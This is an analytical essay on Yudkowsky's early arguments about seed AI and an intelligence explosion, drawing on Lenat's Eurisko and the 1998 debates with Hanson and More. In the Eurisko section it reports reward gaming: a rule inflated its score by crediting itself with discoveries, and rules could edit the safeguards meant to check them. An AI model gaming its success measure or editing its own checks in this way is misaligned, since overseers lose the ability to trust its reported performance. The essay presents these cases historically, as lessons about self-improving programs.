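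Yudkowsky argued that the growth of human knowledge cannot be used to predict a seed AI's progress. Human culture started with a powerful improver, the human brain, whereas a seed AI starts with a very weak one, so its early progress could be slower than exponential. Its improver could later become far better than a brain, and progress could then be faster than exponential. This position is more cautious than "flatline or blow up", and the evidence available in 2002 supported it better.

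He also described how a process that starts out weak becomes strong. At first the programmers alone make every component. When the AI improves one, such as the part that retrieves memories, it becomes one of that component's makers. Any later gain in its general intelligence makes it a better maker, so it may be able to improve the component again. That second improvement does not guarantee a third. If the AI can work on only a few small parts of itself, the extra gains will be small compared with what the programmers do.

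Yudkowsky placed several stages between a compiler and a program that improves itself indefinitely. A program that searches for improvements by brute force can sometimes find a few more with extra computing power, but the computing required rises exponentially, and the program can find only limited kinds of improvement however much it uses. If each improvement takes twice as much computing as the last, the eleventh takes about a thousand times as much as the first. A more advanced program might always find plenty of small improvements, but only its programmers' changes make it intelligent enough to find new kinds. At the next stage, the program's own changes sometimes also have this effect.

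He compared the remaining task, reaching open-ended self-improvement, to climbing a ladder. The improvements the program can find at one rung must together be enough to lift it to the next. They can all be minor if there are enough of them.

His other image was a row of dominoes. He thought people have some sense of how much one improvement will achieve, but the total effect also includes all the improvements it triggers, which depend on how the dominoes are arranged. An initial improvement of 10 adds up to 20 in total if the gain per round, *g*, is 0.5, and to 100 if *g* is 0.9.

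An average gain can hide a single obstacle that stops the process, just as a row of dominoes with narrow gaps nearly everywhere still stops at one gap that is too wide. A program might improve steadily for many rounds and then need an insight that none of its earlier improvements puts within reach. Yudkowsky's architectural bottleneck is such a gap. Human programmers could supply the insight and allow the program to continue, but only if they could find it themselves.

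### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's best-known comparison for the threshold is the first nuclear reactor, which he described in his November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built it at the University of Chicago as a "pile" of alternating graphite and uranium layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. It corresponds to the gain per round. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and sustains itself when *k* reaches 1.

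Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team began pulling out the last of the neutron-absorbing control rods a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off, just as intelligence does in the table when *g* is 0.5 or 0.9. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would not level off. The multiplication factor was now 1.0006, and the reading doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes.

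Yudkowsky argued that 0.9994 and 1.0006 are nearly equal but lead to completely different results. Someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. If a self-improving AI has a similar threshold, then a long record of programs that improve themselves slightly and stop is not good evidence that the next one will stop too. The comparison is strong on this point, which holds for any process in which each event causes more events of the same kind.

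But crossing the threshold in Chicago did not cause an explosion. According to a history from OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, the pile was producing about half a watt, barely enough for a small light bulb. Then Fermi had the emergency rod put back, and the reaction stopped.

A factor above 1 guaranteed that the reaction would grow, but it grew slowly because of the time between one split and the next. At a factor of 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 generations of splitting to double. Most neutrons cause the next split within about a thousandth of a second, and if all of them did, the pile would have doubled roughly every second. A small share, less than 1%, come out seconds or even a minute later, when the fragments of split atoms decay. At 1.0006 the reaction can't sustain itself without these late neutrons, so they stretch the average generation to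 about a tenth of a second and the doubling time to two minutes. Yudkowsky mentioned the late neutrons in passing but didn't say that they made the pile controllable by giving people time to respond.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out the main remaining difference. A pile repeats the same event, whereas a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. The pile also had far more uranium than it could use up in 28 minutes, so its multiplication factor hardly changed. A program may use up its best improvements early, in which case its gain per round will fall. Yudkowsky thought that one could still ignore the details and ask for the AI's average multiplication factor, but this works only if the average is fairly stable.

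Tyrrell, a commenter on the post, objected instead that Fermi had a precise theory, which he used to predict what would happen at which layer. Yudkowsky had no such theory of AI, so in Tyrrell's view the story did not show where Hanson's reasoning went wrong. Another reader answered that the story was only meant to make a sudden change plausible. That seems fair. The story shows that a threshold can be sharp and easy to miss, but it gives no reason to think that AI has one within reach.

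### Round length and measurement

The 1998 model doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. With a gain of 1.1, a program needs 49 rounds to go from 100 to 10,000. That would take seven weeks at one round a day, but almost half a century at one round a year, which is too slow to call an explosion. The length of a round could easily vary this much, since a program can change a few lines of its code in seconds, while testing a new architecture might take weeks and making a new kind of chip takes years.

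The length of a round can matter more than whether the gain is above the threshold. A program with a gain of 0.99 and daily rounds gets from 100 to 1,000 in under eight months, though it will eventually halt. A program with a gain of 1.1 and yearly rounds will never halt, but it takes 25 years to reach 1,000. For anyone worried about the next decade, the program below the threshold is the greater concern. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that recent economic models of self-improving AI have largely neglected it.

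Yudkowsky also never measured the gain per round, and it is not clear how he could have. Economists can measure a factory's output because it makes the same product many times. But every discovery is different, as he noted in his 2008 post, so it is hard to find a common unit for them.

The choice of unit can decide which side of the threshold a program is on. Ord points out that chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose each version of a chess program is rated 100 Elo points above the last. Measured in Elo, every improvement is the same size, so the gain per round is exactly 1. Measured in strength, each improvement is 1.78 times the one before. The program's chance of beating a fixed opponent that started as its equal, ignoring draws, rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85%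 and 91%, so by that measure the improvements shrink and can never take it past 100%. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so nobody can say which description would be right for a seed AI.

Yudkowsky's ladder avoids this problem, because whether a program can reach the next rung does not depend on a scale. But even with a perfect scale, the early rounds would give little warning, because they would look much the same on either side of the threshold. If a program starts at 100 and first improves by 10, it reaches 196 after ten rounds with a gain of 0.99 and 205 with a gain of 1.01.

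## What the first program would have to be able to do

A program's first few gains are weak evidence of whether it will keep improving, so Yudkowsky looked at what a program can do to its own code and at why earlier self-improving programs had stopped.

### The compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic* (2008) considers an exception to the rule that an optimising compiler can speed itself up only once. If a compiler has a time limit and knows more optimisations than it can try before stopping, a faster version will get through more of them, so a second pass helps.

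If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, it gets 20% more done on the next pass, which raises the total speed-up to 24%. A third pass raises it to 24.8%, and with further passes the total approaches 25%. Each increase is a fifth of the one before, so the gain per round is 0.2. This estimate is generous because it assumes that later optimisations are as valuable as earlier ones.

More time would not help such a compiler, because it has to preserve what a program does. When it works on itself, it can make its methods run faster but can't acquire better ones. To keep improving for long, a program must be able to change its methods, as Lenat's Eurisko could.

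### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program, which discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to ones it already had. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". AM then stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to its failure to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the new fields it had opened.

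Lenat's main account of the later program, *EURISKO* (1983), also explains why AM had worked. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP. Its test for "a set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Mathematical ideas happen to be short in LISP, so a small blind edit often produces another good idea. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, more of its edits produced nonsense.

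Lenat planned for Eurisko's heuristics to work on heuristics, just as AM's had worked on mathematics. Each rule had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them more than a page of code, and at first nearly every edit made a rule useless or worse. Over six years Lenat broke the rules up into dozens of small labelled slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce meaningful rules. A program with full access to its own code gains little from that access unless a fair share of the changes it can generate are sensible, a requirement the threshold argument tends to omit.

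In one example of the loop, Eurisko followed its rule of generalising anything with a long record of success, and generalised another of its rules by replacing an AND between two conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote and tested several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One that survived prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Eurisko had become slightly better at improving its own rules, which is self-improvement in the full sense, though on a tiny scale.

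### Fleets and circuits

Eurisko's best-known success was in a national tournament for the war game *Traveller*, in which each entrant spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about fifty adjustable features. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers.

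Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only 5, but it had enough ships to keep fighting. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

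The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour. One general rule it carried over from the year before was to choose a design nearly as extreme as the game allowed.

Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and learned little about naval warfare. Under one rule, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit removed only one person and left enough crew to run the ship.

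Eurisko also worked on three-dimensional computer chips. It came up with a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, and about one in every 500 of its plausible candidate devices was interesting. Here too a person made an important choice. The program started at the level of electric charges moving through materials, but James Gibbons, a Stanford professor advising the project, decided that this level was too low and had it work with conduction paths instead.

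Lenat contributed a great deal to the tournament victories. He typed in 146 concepts to describe the game and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. During Eurisko's roughly 1,300 hours of computing time, he checked it each morning, deleted rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko about 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

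### What Eurisko did to its own code

Eurisko's changes to its own code went much worse than its fleet designs, and they matter more for the threshold argument. LISP has a slow test for whether two things are equal and a fast one that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Eurisko found how the two were related and began replacing the slow test with the fast one in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs. Lenat compared a large program to an organism, which a random change is far more likely to harm than to improve.

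Douglas Lenat stored Eurisko's main control loop where the program's rules could edit it, hoping that the program would improve how it chose what to work on. These edits "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's limited knowledge of programming.

Another rule quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, which excited Lenat until he found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Because the rules could edit any safeguard he wrote, he eventually had to make a small part of the program that they could not edit. A self-improving program therefore also needs a measure of success that is easier to raise by improving than by cheating.

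### Why it stalled

Lenat wrote his 1983 account while he was still looking forward to the next tournament, so it can't explain the final stall. He later said that Eurisko knew too little. In his view, programs learn slowly when they have little knowledge to connect new things to, and a cleverer design doesn't change that, so he started Cyc. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that software breaks down on problems its builders did not foresee, and they proposed giving it common-sense knowledge to fix this.

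Hanson found this plausible. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky hadn't said what was wrong with Lenat's theory. Yudkowsky also thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and Hanson thought anyone who believed that should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. If the lesson is right, it weakens the threshold argument. Knowledge of this kind comes in millions of small pieces, and a program can't get them by rewriting itself, so an improvement in its design would lead to little further improvement.

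In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko stalled because it could not program new domains. In *Recursion Magic* he wrote that it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most possible designs and go straight to promising ones. Eurisko's changes were either blind or the product of some simple rule, so he was not surprised that they led to too few further changes.

Yudkowsky's first explanation relied on second-hand accounts. In a 1996 post, *Creative AI Shortcut?*, he had complained that he could not find any of the program's internal details. In *EURISKO article obtained* (1999), he announced that he had one of Lenat's papers, which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen.

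Still, Lenat's account fits the 1998 explanation fairly well. Eurisko could refine its description of a domain, for instance by replacing lists of chip parts that had grown too long with separate lists of gates, wires and other components. But it never wrote such a description from nothing, and it needed Lenat's 146 concepts before it could start on *Traveller*.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Eurisko's poor grasp of programming could have been due to a lack of insight or a lack of facts about programs. Its history can't show which, because nobody ran the same program with a hundred times the knowledge to see whether it went further. Haase, who built a successor called Cyrano, concluded instead that a discovery program has to be able to use the concepts it creates to create more. Any feedback loop requires this ability, but having it doesn't determine how strong the loop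 will be.

### The recovered source code

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, so nobody else could check how much the program had done on its own. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), an appeal to LessWrong readers, asked whether Eurisko was like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The question was reasonable, because Lenat went through the program's rules every morning.

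The code turned up in late 2023, after Lenat's death. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes searching the web for file names printed in Lenat's thesis. The search led to a public archive of old Stanford computer files, where Lenat's files had been password-protected during his lifetime. They included AM, Eurisko and material related to *Traveller*. Another programmer then got Eurisko to run with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the program with instructions for running it.

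So far this has confirmed only that Eurisko existed and that it runs. Neither programmer reports repeating the fleet designs or testing how far Eurisko gets when nobody prunes its rules. The second test would be more valuable, because the only evidence for the 60/40 split is Lenat's own account.

### Understanding architecture, and a sense for code

Eurisko was also Yudkowsky's main precedent for his view that the decisive ability is understanding one's own architecture. He argued that a program without this understanding can only optimise the parts it already has, while a program with it can write itself new abilities or a better overall design. Suppose an AI plans slowly because it searches its whole memory at every step. If it didn't understand its architecture, it might make each search a little faster, but if it did, it could see that planning doesn't need most of those searches and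 write a planner that avoids them.

This makes sense as an account of what Eurisko could not do, but it is weaker as a claim about where every self-improving program will get stuck, because it generalises from one program.

Yudkowsky also thought an AI might become a better programmer than its makers while remaining less intelligent than them in most other ways. Someone who looks at a photograph of a table sees at once that the cup is in front of the jug, because the visual cortex works this out before conscious thinking starts. Humans have no comparable part of the brain for code, because programming did not exist while the brain was evolving, so programmers have to reason through it line by line. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex, drawing a picture one pixel at a time.

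An AI's designers could give it a module for working with code, which Yudkowsky called a "codic cortex". *The Plan to Singularity* lists four things the module would do: represent code, notice simple facts about it, understand what its parts are for, and invent new code to meet a goal. For example, if a program sorted a long list of names every time someone added one, the module would represent the sorting routine and notice that the list was already almost in order. It would understand that the sorting makes later searches quick, and might then invent a routine that just puts each new name in the right place.

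Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that with a sense like this, even a mind with "relatively primitive general intelligence" might program better than humans. It would also have a computer's speed and would not get bored. Compilers already write most low-level code better than people do, without understanding any of it, because they can spend far more effort on each line than a person would think worthwhile.

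The general idea is plausible, because machines easily do some things that people find hard, such as long division. But the analogy with sight works much better for noticing things than for understanding or inventing them. Eurisko, for example, detected a real relationship between two parts of LISP, and acting on it mostly produced bugs. The programmers would also have to build the code sense without having one themselves. Yudkowsky had some reason for optimism about this, since he thought that sensory systems depended less on the rest of a mind than other abilities did, and that research on them was making real progress.

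### The stages of 2002

The first scale in *Levels of Organization* measures how well the AI understands code. At the lowest level, the AI can rearrange code without changing the method, as when a compiler moves a calculation out of a loop so that the computer does it once instead of a million times.

At the next stage, the AI has simple beliefs about what code is for. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a collection of data from which a program always takes the most recently added item. Programmers can store a stack in one block of memory or as a chain in which each item points to the next. The AI would know what the two methods have in common, so it could replace one with the other. Yudkowsky thought no AI of the time could work this out for itself.

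After that, the AI can connect its algorithms with measures of how well it is thinking. If it takes too long to recall useful memories, it can invent a new filing system and test whether recall gets faster. At the highest level, it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace that intelligence down to particular lines of code. It might find that it is bad at analogies, realise that no part of it compares the structure of two memories, and write one that does. Yudkowsky warned that an AI that can invent algorithms may still invent worse ones than its programmers would.

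The scale for finding improvements measures how soon the AI runs out of them. The examples in this table are not his, and they all concern an AI working on its own memory.

| What the AI can find | Example |
|---|---|
| Whatever its fixed routines detect, until they run out | It deletes every memory that it has stored twice, and then it is finished |
| A little more if it gets a lot more computing power, but always of the same kind | It tries millions of settings for how long to keep each memory |
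| Plenty of small improvements, but new kinds only after its programmers make it more intelligent | It keeps speeding up recall, but groups memories by meaning only after the programmers give it concepts |
| Sometimes a new kind, as a result of its own changes | Better recall brings up several old mistakes together, and it starts to fix their common cause |

A project with 200 components illustrates the scale for who does the work. At first, the AI helps the programmers no more than an ordinary compiler would. Later it can improve five of the components, which is encouraging but doesn't speed up the project. Later still, it maintains 150 of them and the system would fail without it, but every important idea still comes from the programmers. At the last stage Yudkowsky listed, the AI and the programmers have the same kind of ideas, but the programmers have better ones or more time to work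 on them.

Eurisko's 40% share of the credit for winning at *Traveller* was for designing fleets, so using that figure would place it too high on this scale. It contributed much less to its own development, finding a few useful rules and some minor improvements to its code.

### Where the list stops

The table above stops just short of open-ended self-improvement, the ability the threshold argument depends on. Another scale, for overall intelligence, runs from tools to "infrahuman" AI, which has a human kind of intelligence but much less of it.

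Yudkowsky pointed out these gaps himself. He traced the taboo on discussing human-level AI to earlier failed claims to have reached it, and he wanted readers to be able to judge his stages without first accepting that any AI would get through them. After the list, he described the missing stages in a few sentences.

This explains why he left them out of the list, but his short description of them does not resolve the main difficulty. An AI at the last listed stage sometimes opens up new kinds of improvement by itself, but to continue without programmers it has to do so every time it runs out. Eurisko could do this a little, through its rules about rules, and still stalled. The 2002 scales do not specify what further ability a program would need to keep going.

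### Flare, Aicore and Elisson

*The Plan to Singularity* had proposed reaching these abilities through a series of software projects, which Yudkowsky worked out backwards from the finished seed AI.

The easiest project was Flare, a programming language that would store programs and data in XML, a text format that is easy to extend with labels. A label might record that a list is always in alphabetical order, a fact that usually only the programmer knows. Another project, Aicore, was a general reasoning system to which programmers could add modules for particular subjects, the most important being source code. The first version of Aicore would have roughly Eurisko's abilities and would not be able to learn new domains independently or change its own architecture.

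With a later version, AIs around the world would share the heuristics they found. Yudkowsky worried that this shared pool might produce all its interesting results in the first two days and then stall, as Eurisko had.

The next step was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen, a fellow enthusiast for the Singularity. The AI would read machine code as easily as Flare and could translate between them, giving it access to every part of its own program. Unlike an ordinary compiler, it would also have a reasonable idea of what the code was for. Yudkowsky still expected it to produce only a superbly optimised version of the existing design, because creating a new one would take "a fundamental spark of creativity".

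Elisson, the seed AI, was supposed to have that spark. Its programmers would explain every level of it in a form it could use, from individual lines of code to the reasons behind the whole design, and give it the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky thought that once Elisson fully understood itself, it would be close to inventing improvements. He argued that a search through all possible designs would in theory find a better one, so a self-modifying mind that understood searching should be able to find one in practice.

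This is the weakest step in the plan. No computer could get through all possible designs, so an inventor has to know which ones to ignore. He later found that Eurisko lacked this insight, and the plan doesn't explain how Elisson would acquire it. The earlier projects would make a program's code readable to the program, which is useful, but Eurisko could already read and edit much of its own code.

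None of this software existed when Yudkowsky described it. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no final design, and he called the first version of Aicore "simply an idea". He later replaced the whole sequence with three stages of a single seed AI. By 2002 he was calling optimising compilers an obvious step, "but a tiny one".

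## Where the threshold lies relative to human ability

Yudkowsky never had a seed AI to test, so he could only estimate how capable a program at the self-improvement threshold would be compared with a human. His estimate changed several times between 1998 and 2002, and he became less sure of it.

### How the estimate changed

In *Human AI to superhuman*, a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) placed the start of the sudden "snap" upwards below human ability. The AI would then be at human level only for a moment, and would stop rising only when it was intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

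Hanson asked what this was based on, if not on an analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky based it on his own design instead. He was fairly confident that there would be snaps and bottlenecks, and he thought he had shown that the first bottleneck would come after simple optimisation and before human intelligence. He admitted that he was "just guessing" where in that range it would be.

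In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he was still revising in 2000, Yudkowsky expected AI to pass quickly through the range around human level, from considerably dumber than human to considerably smarter. His evidence was that Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. He inferred that programming ability should jump near human level, where a self-modifying AI needs it. This evidence is weak because Neanderthals never had computers, and modern humans lived without them for tens of thousands of years. People can program today because of mathematics and schooling as well as their brains, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. If the AI did stop at human level, which he thought unlikely, the project would have to announce it and "hope for the best".

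In the 2001 post on milestones, Yudkowsky advised developers to be conservative about the work ahead and assume that even a human kind of intelligence would take them a great deal of effort. For safety, they should assume that a takeoff could begin much earlier, even while the program was still modifying itself without any general intelligence. He guessed that the takeoff would actually begin between these two points, well before the program had a human amount of intelligence.

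By 2002 Yudkowsky was writing that nobody had any idea where the threshold was. He meant this mainly as a warning, since he was asking how soon things could happen rather than how late. But the same ignorance also allows for a threshold well above human ability.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The threshold was therefore above the level of any system those attempts had produced, but the failures don't show how far above.

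### More's objection

In the 1998 debate, Max More objected that human-level minds already exist and have not made themselves much smarter. Cognitive scientists had not raised anyone above human-level intelligence, and he saw no reason why human-level AIs should do better.

He agreed that faster hardware would probably make a human-level AI think faster than any person. But the AI would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning, and it would have to wait for experiments and work with slower minds. A community of researchers can also match some of its speed by dividing up the work. He argued that faster thinking would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

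More claimed that the first step beyond human level might take years, decades or even centuries. He did not claim that progress would end at human level, and he even expected that a superintelligence would find the next step easier than people find the first.

Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a process directed by genes wires each human brain as it grows, so a scientist who learns more about intelligence does not get a better-wired brain. If human minds are stuck, he argued, that process is the cause. It is far less intelligent than a person, and he doubted it could invent new architectures. A seed AI would apply its full intelligence to the code that produces it, so the human record is a poor guide to what it could do.

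This answers part of the objection. An AI could copy itself, change a few lines, test the copy and discard it if it was worse, and no neuroscientist can do that with a brain. But More's complaint was that people lack good ideas about intelligence, and being able to edit a mind does not supply them. By 1998, AI researchers had been editing their own programs for over forty years and still didn't know how to make one generally intelligent. They are a closer comparison than neuroscientists, since they are human-level minds with full access to the code they want to improve. Unlike them, however, a human-level AI would have a working mind to start from, and improving one may be much easier than inventing one.

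Yudkowsky also asked whether he could make himself superintelligent if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his own neurons. He didn't know, because he might not free up enough brainpower for large gains, and he thought he would accidentally cripple himself first. By his account, human intelligence and the ability to rewrite one's own brain might not be enough, and an AI would need something else that humans lack.

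Hanson also objected that cultures change themselves by choosing to change what adults teach the young, so he considered them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". He therefore thought their history, which lacked sudden jumps in level, was relevant. Yudkowsky had cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons as a sharp event, but Hanson pointed out that their numbers didn't grow a hundredfold in a few years. The later distinction between weak and strong self-improvement partly answers his objection about cultures, but it doesn't show that changing brains as well as knowledge would make progress sudden.

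### Human level as a general bottleneck

Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right for another reason. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or a sign of a universal bottleneck. He wrote that "the same place as all the other sentients" would not be a bad guess for where AIs would suddenly halt.

The idea troubled him because it fitted his own principle, which he called Algernon's Law after the story *Flowers for Algernon*. Under this principle, any simple change that greatly increased human intelligence must have some evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would already have made it. Human intelligence might then be about as high as simple changes can take it.

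He had two answers. One was that the disadvantage may not matter to a machine. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a larger brain has to be useful enough to justify the extra food it needs, whereas an AI's owners can pay a larger electricity bill. The other was that extra neurons would make a mental ability much better. For this he relied on evidence he had "personally witnessed" and could not formally prove, which makes it weak support. His example from computing, the chess computer Deep Thought, is better. It showed that enough extra computation can make even a simple search play qualitatively better, though chess suits this method unusually well.

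The bottleneck idea has a weakness he didn't mention. Humans are a single species with nearly the same brain design, so their similar intelligence is closer to one observation than to billions. It is weak evidence of where a differently designed mind would stop.

### Human abilities at machine speed

A human-equivalent AI could work on its own code, because humans can program, but this alone gains little. If twenty people built the AI and it is as good as one of them, it adds one worker to the team. Yudkowsky's case for a rapid rise therefore depends on what happens when human abilities run on a machine.

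Yudkowsky used the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. A Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, blank out for a fraction of a second, and have the results of a million moves. With closer integration, he would not notice the search, and the dozen positions he considered would be the most plausible ones five moves ahead. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with every human ability would be far beyond human-equivalent.

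*Levels of Organization* lists other advantages an AI would have over people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip in 2002 could carry out a billion steps a second, or five million for each firing. A program doesn't lose its place in a long calculation. It might also share thoughts and skills directly with other AIs, whereas people have to explain theirs in words.

But Yudkowsky warned that the advantages of ordinary programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". The brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once, and its hardware is suited to recognising patterns. A computer might have to use most of its speed to imitate this. If a program needs five million steps to do what the brain does in one firing, it thinks no faster than a person.

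An AI is likely to have very uneven abilities. It could match people's overall results while lacking some human abilities if its speed compensated for them. By the time it gained the last of those abilities, it would already be well ahead of people in the others. For this reason, Yudkowsky called human-equivalent AI a "chimera", meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would ever closely resemble a human in ability, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. An AI could outperform everyone at chess and programming and still run out of ways to improve itself. Uneven ability also makes "below human level" ambiguous, since a seed AI might be a poor conversationalist, an average scientist and an excellent programmer.

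### Running out of hardware

Yudkowsky also conceded to More that an efficient seed AI with no spare hardware might stall at human level. Such an AI would have only some human abilities and would make up for the missing ones with machine speed.

Yudkowsky did not derive his ten-year limit on the stall. The two or three doublings of computing power that he imagined would take three to six years at the pace of Moore's law. If the AI needed a thousand times more power, it would have to wait fifteen to twenty years for ten doublings. He mentioned that a huge increase might be necessary but thought it unlikely, and the ten-year limit depends on that judgement.

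In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed that a project with inadequate hardware rent the best computer available and, if that failed, continue the research until a better one existed. By 2002 he thought a project might not have to wait, because an impressive result could attract enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky noted that our ancestors took five million years to evolve a prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, about six times as large as expected for a primate of their size. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, so a sixfold increase in computing power need not have a similar effect.

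More hardware may not help an AI that is limited by a missing idea rather than by a lack of hardware, unless it lets the AI find the idea by searching more widely. An AI also does not pass the self-improvement threshold just because its owners keep buying it computers. It could become more intelligent than any human this way and still stop improving when they stopped buying more.

### Would stopping at human level be a coincidence?

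Yudkowsky made his most general argument in 2002. He reasoned that humans, as the first species intelligent enough for culture to grow quickly and for some members to study intelligence, would be near the minimum level required whether or not an upper limit was nearby. He also argued that our species is young compared with its predecessor, *Homo erectus*, so evolution had not obviously finished raising intelligence. Even if it had, a limit on what evolution can do with neurons would not necessarily apply to programmers working with transistors.

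An AI would reach human level and stay there only if something blocked every route to improvement, including better code, faster chips and more computers, at the same point. Yudkowsky thought this was "too much coincidence".

The argument is convincing against a permanent stop at human level, but much less effective against More, who expected progress to continue slowly. Suppose that human ability runs from 90 to 110 on some scale. An AI that gains one point a year takes twenty years to cross that range, and one that gains a point a week takes twenty weeks. Even the slower AI never stops, so its long stay in the human range requires no coincidence. Evolutionary history gives no reason to expect AI to slow down at human level, or to expect it to be moving quickly when it gets there.

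Yudkowsky attributed the speed to recursive self-improvement, but the coincidence argument does not establish how strong that effect is. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the returns from reinvesting intelligence as the key issue.

Human limits might also explain a temporary stop near human level. In the hardware stall, the AI gets stuck partly because its code is only as efficient as its human creators could make it. An AI that depended on people for new ideas might slow down near human level for a similar reason.

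The point about the first species also casts doubt on the 1998 estimate. If humans are barely intelligent enough to do AI research, a somewhat less intelligent mind presumably could not do it, and so could not redesign itself. A seed AI could inherit human knowledge and would not have to invent computers. But if it started below human level, it would also need machine speed and a sense for code to make up for its lower intelligence, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of how much either would help.

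## Plans and dates drawn from the argument

Yudkowsky set dates for a seed AI while he was still guessing where the threshold was. The argument made this look reasonable because people would only have to build a program that starts below human level. That was an engineering project, and *The Plan to Singularity* gave it a list of parts, a staff and a budget. Nobody could schedule the design of a superintelligence itself, because nobody knew what one would look like. Yudkowsky called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it.

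### The race against nanotechnology

The plan's target was 2010, with 2005 preferred. These dates were Yudkowsky's estimate of the deadline for building AI before nanotechnology was developed, not the dates he thought most likely for AI. He thought nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, most probably through war, and wanted at least one mind beyond human level to exist first, with enough power to prevent that. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

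To work that fast, he wanted to copy the growth of the Web, where small teams had written the basic protocols and everyone else had supplied the content. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. He argued that each brilliant idea attracts more programmers to an open project, but in a closed project it only adds work for the same few people.

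Companies would join in because the AI would save them money. Yudkowsky wanted to sell it as a tool for writing and debugging software. He did not want to promise investors that it would replace human experts, since AI companies had made that promise before and failed. Information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a moderate saving could support an industry. An AI that works on other people's source code is also a step towards one that works on its own code.

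He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. One programmer would work on the Flare language while he worked on the first reasoning system. The staff would later grow to a couple of dozen, and he thought a group of that size could probably reach superintelligence if it had unlimited time. He also thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground, if politicians interfered.

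Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. Some people would survive in space stations, and the project would already have designed a "brute-force" seed AI to run on computers built by nanotechnology. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. The design in effect used hardware to lower the threshold. He considered it the most effective preparation, though he left open whether brute force could bring a program to human intelligence.

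The first version of the plan came out on 1 January 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. After the Singularity Institute opened, Yudkowsky added a note saying that a private team would do the work and that much of the plan was obsolete. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute no longer intended to develop in the open. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

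### From 2035 to 2008

In January 2001 a mailing-list subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date and gave four reasons for the change.

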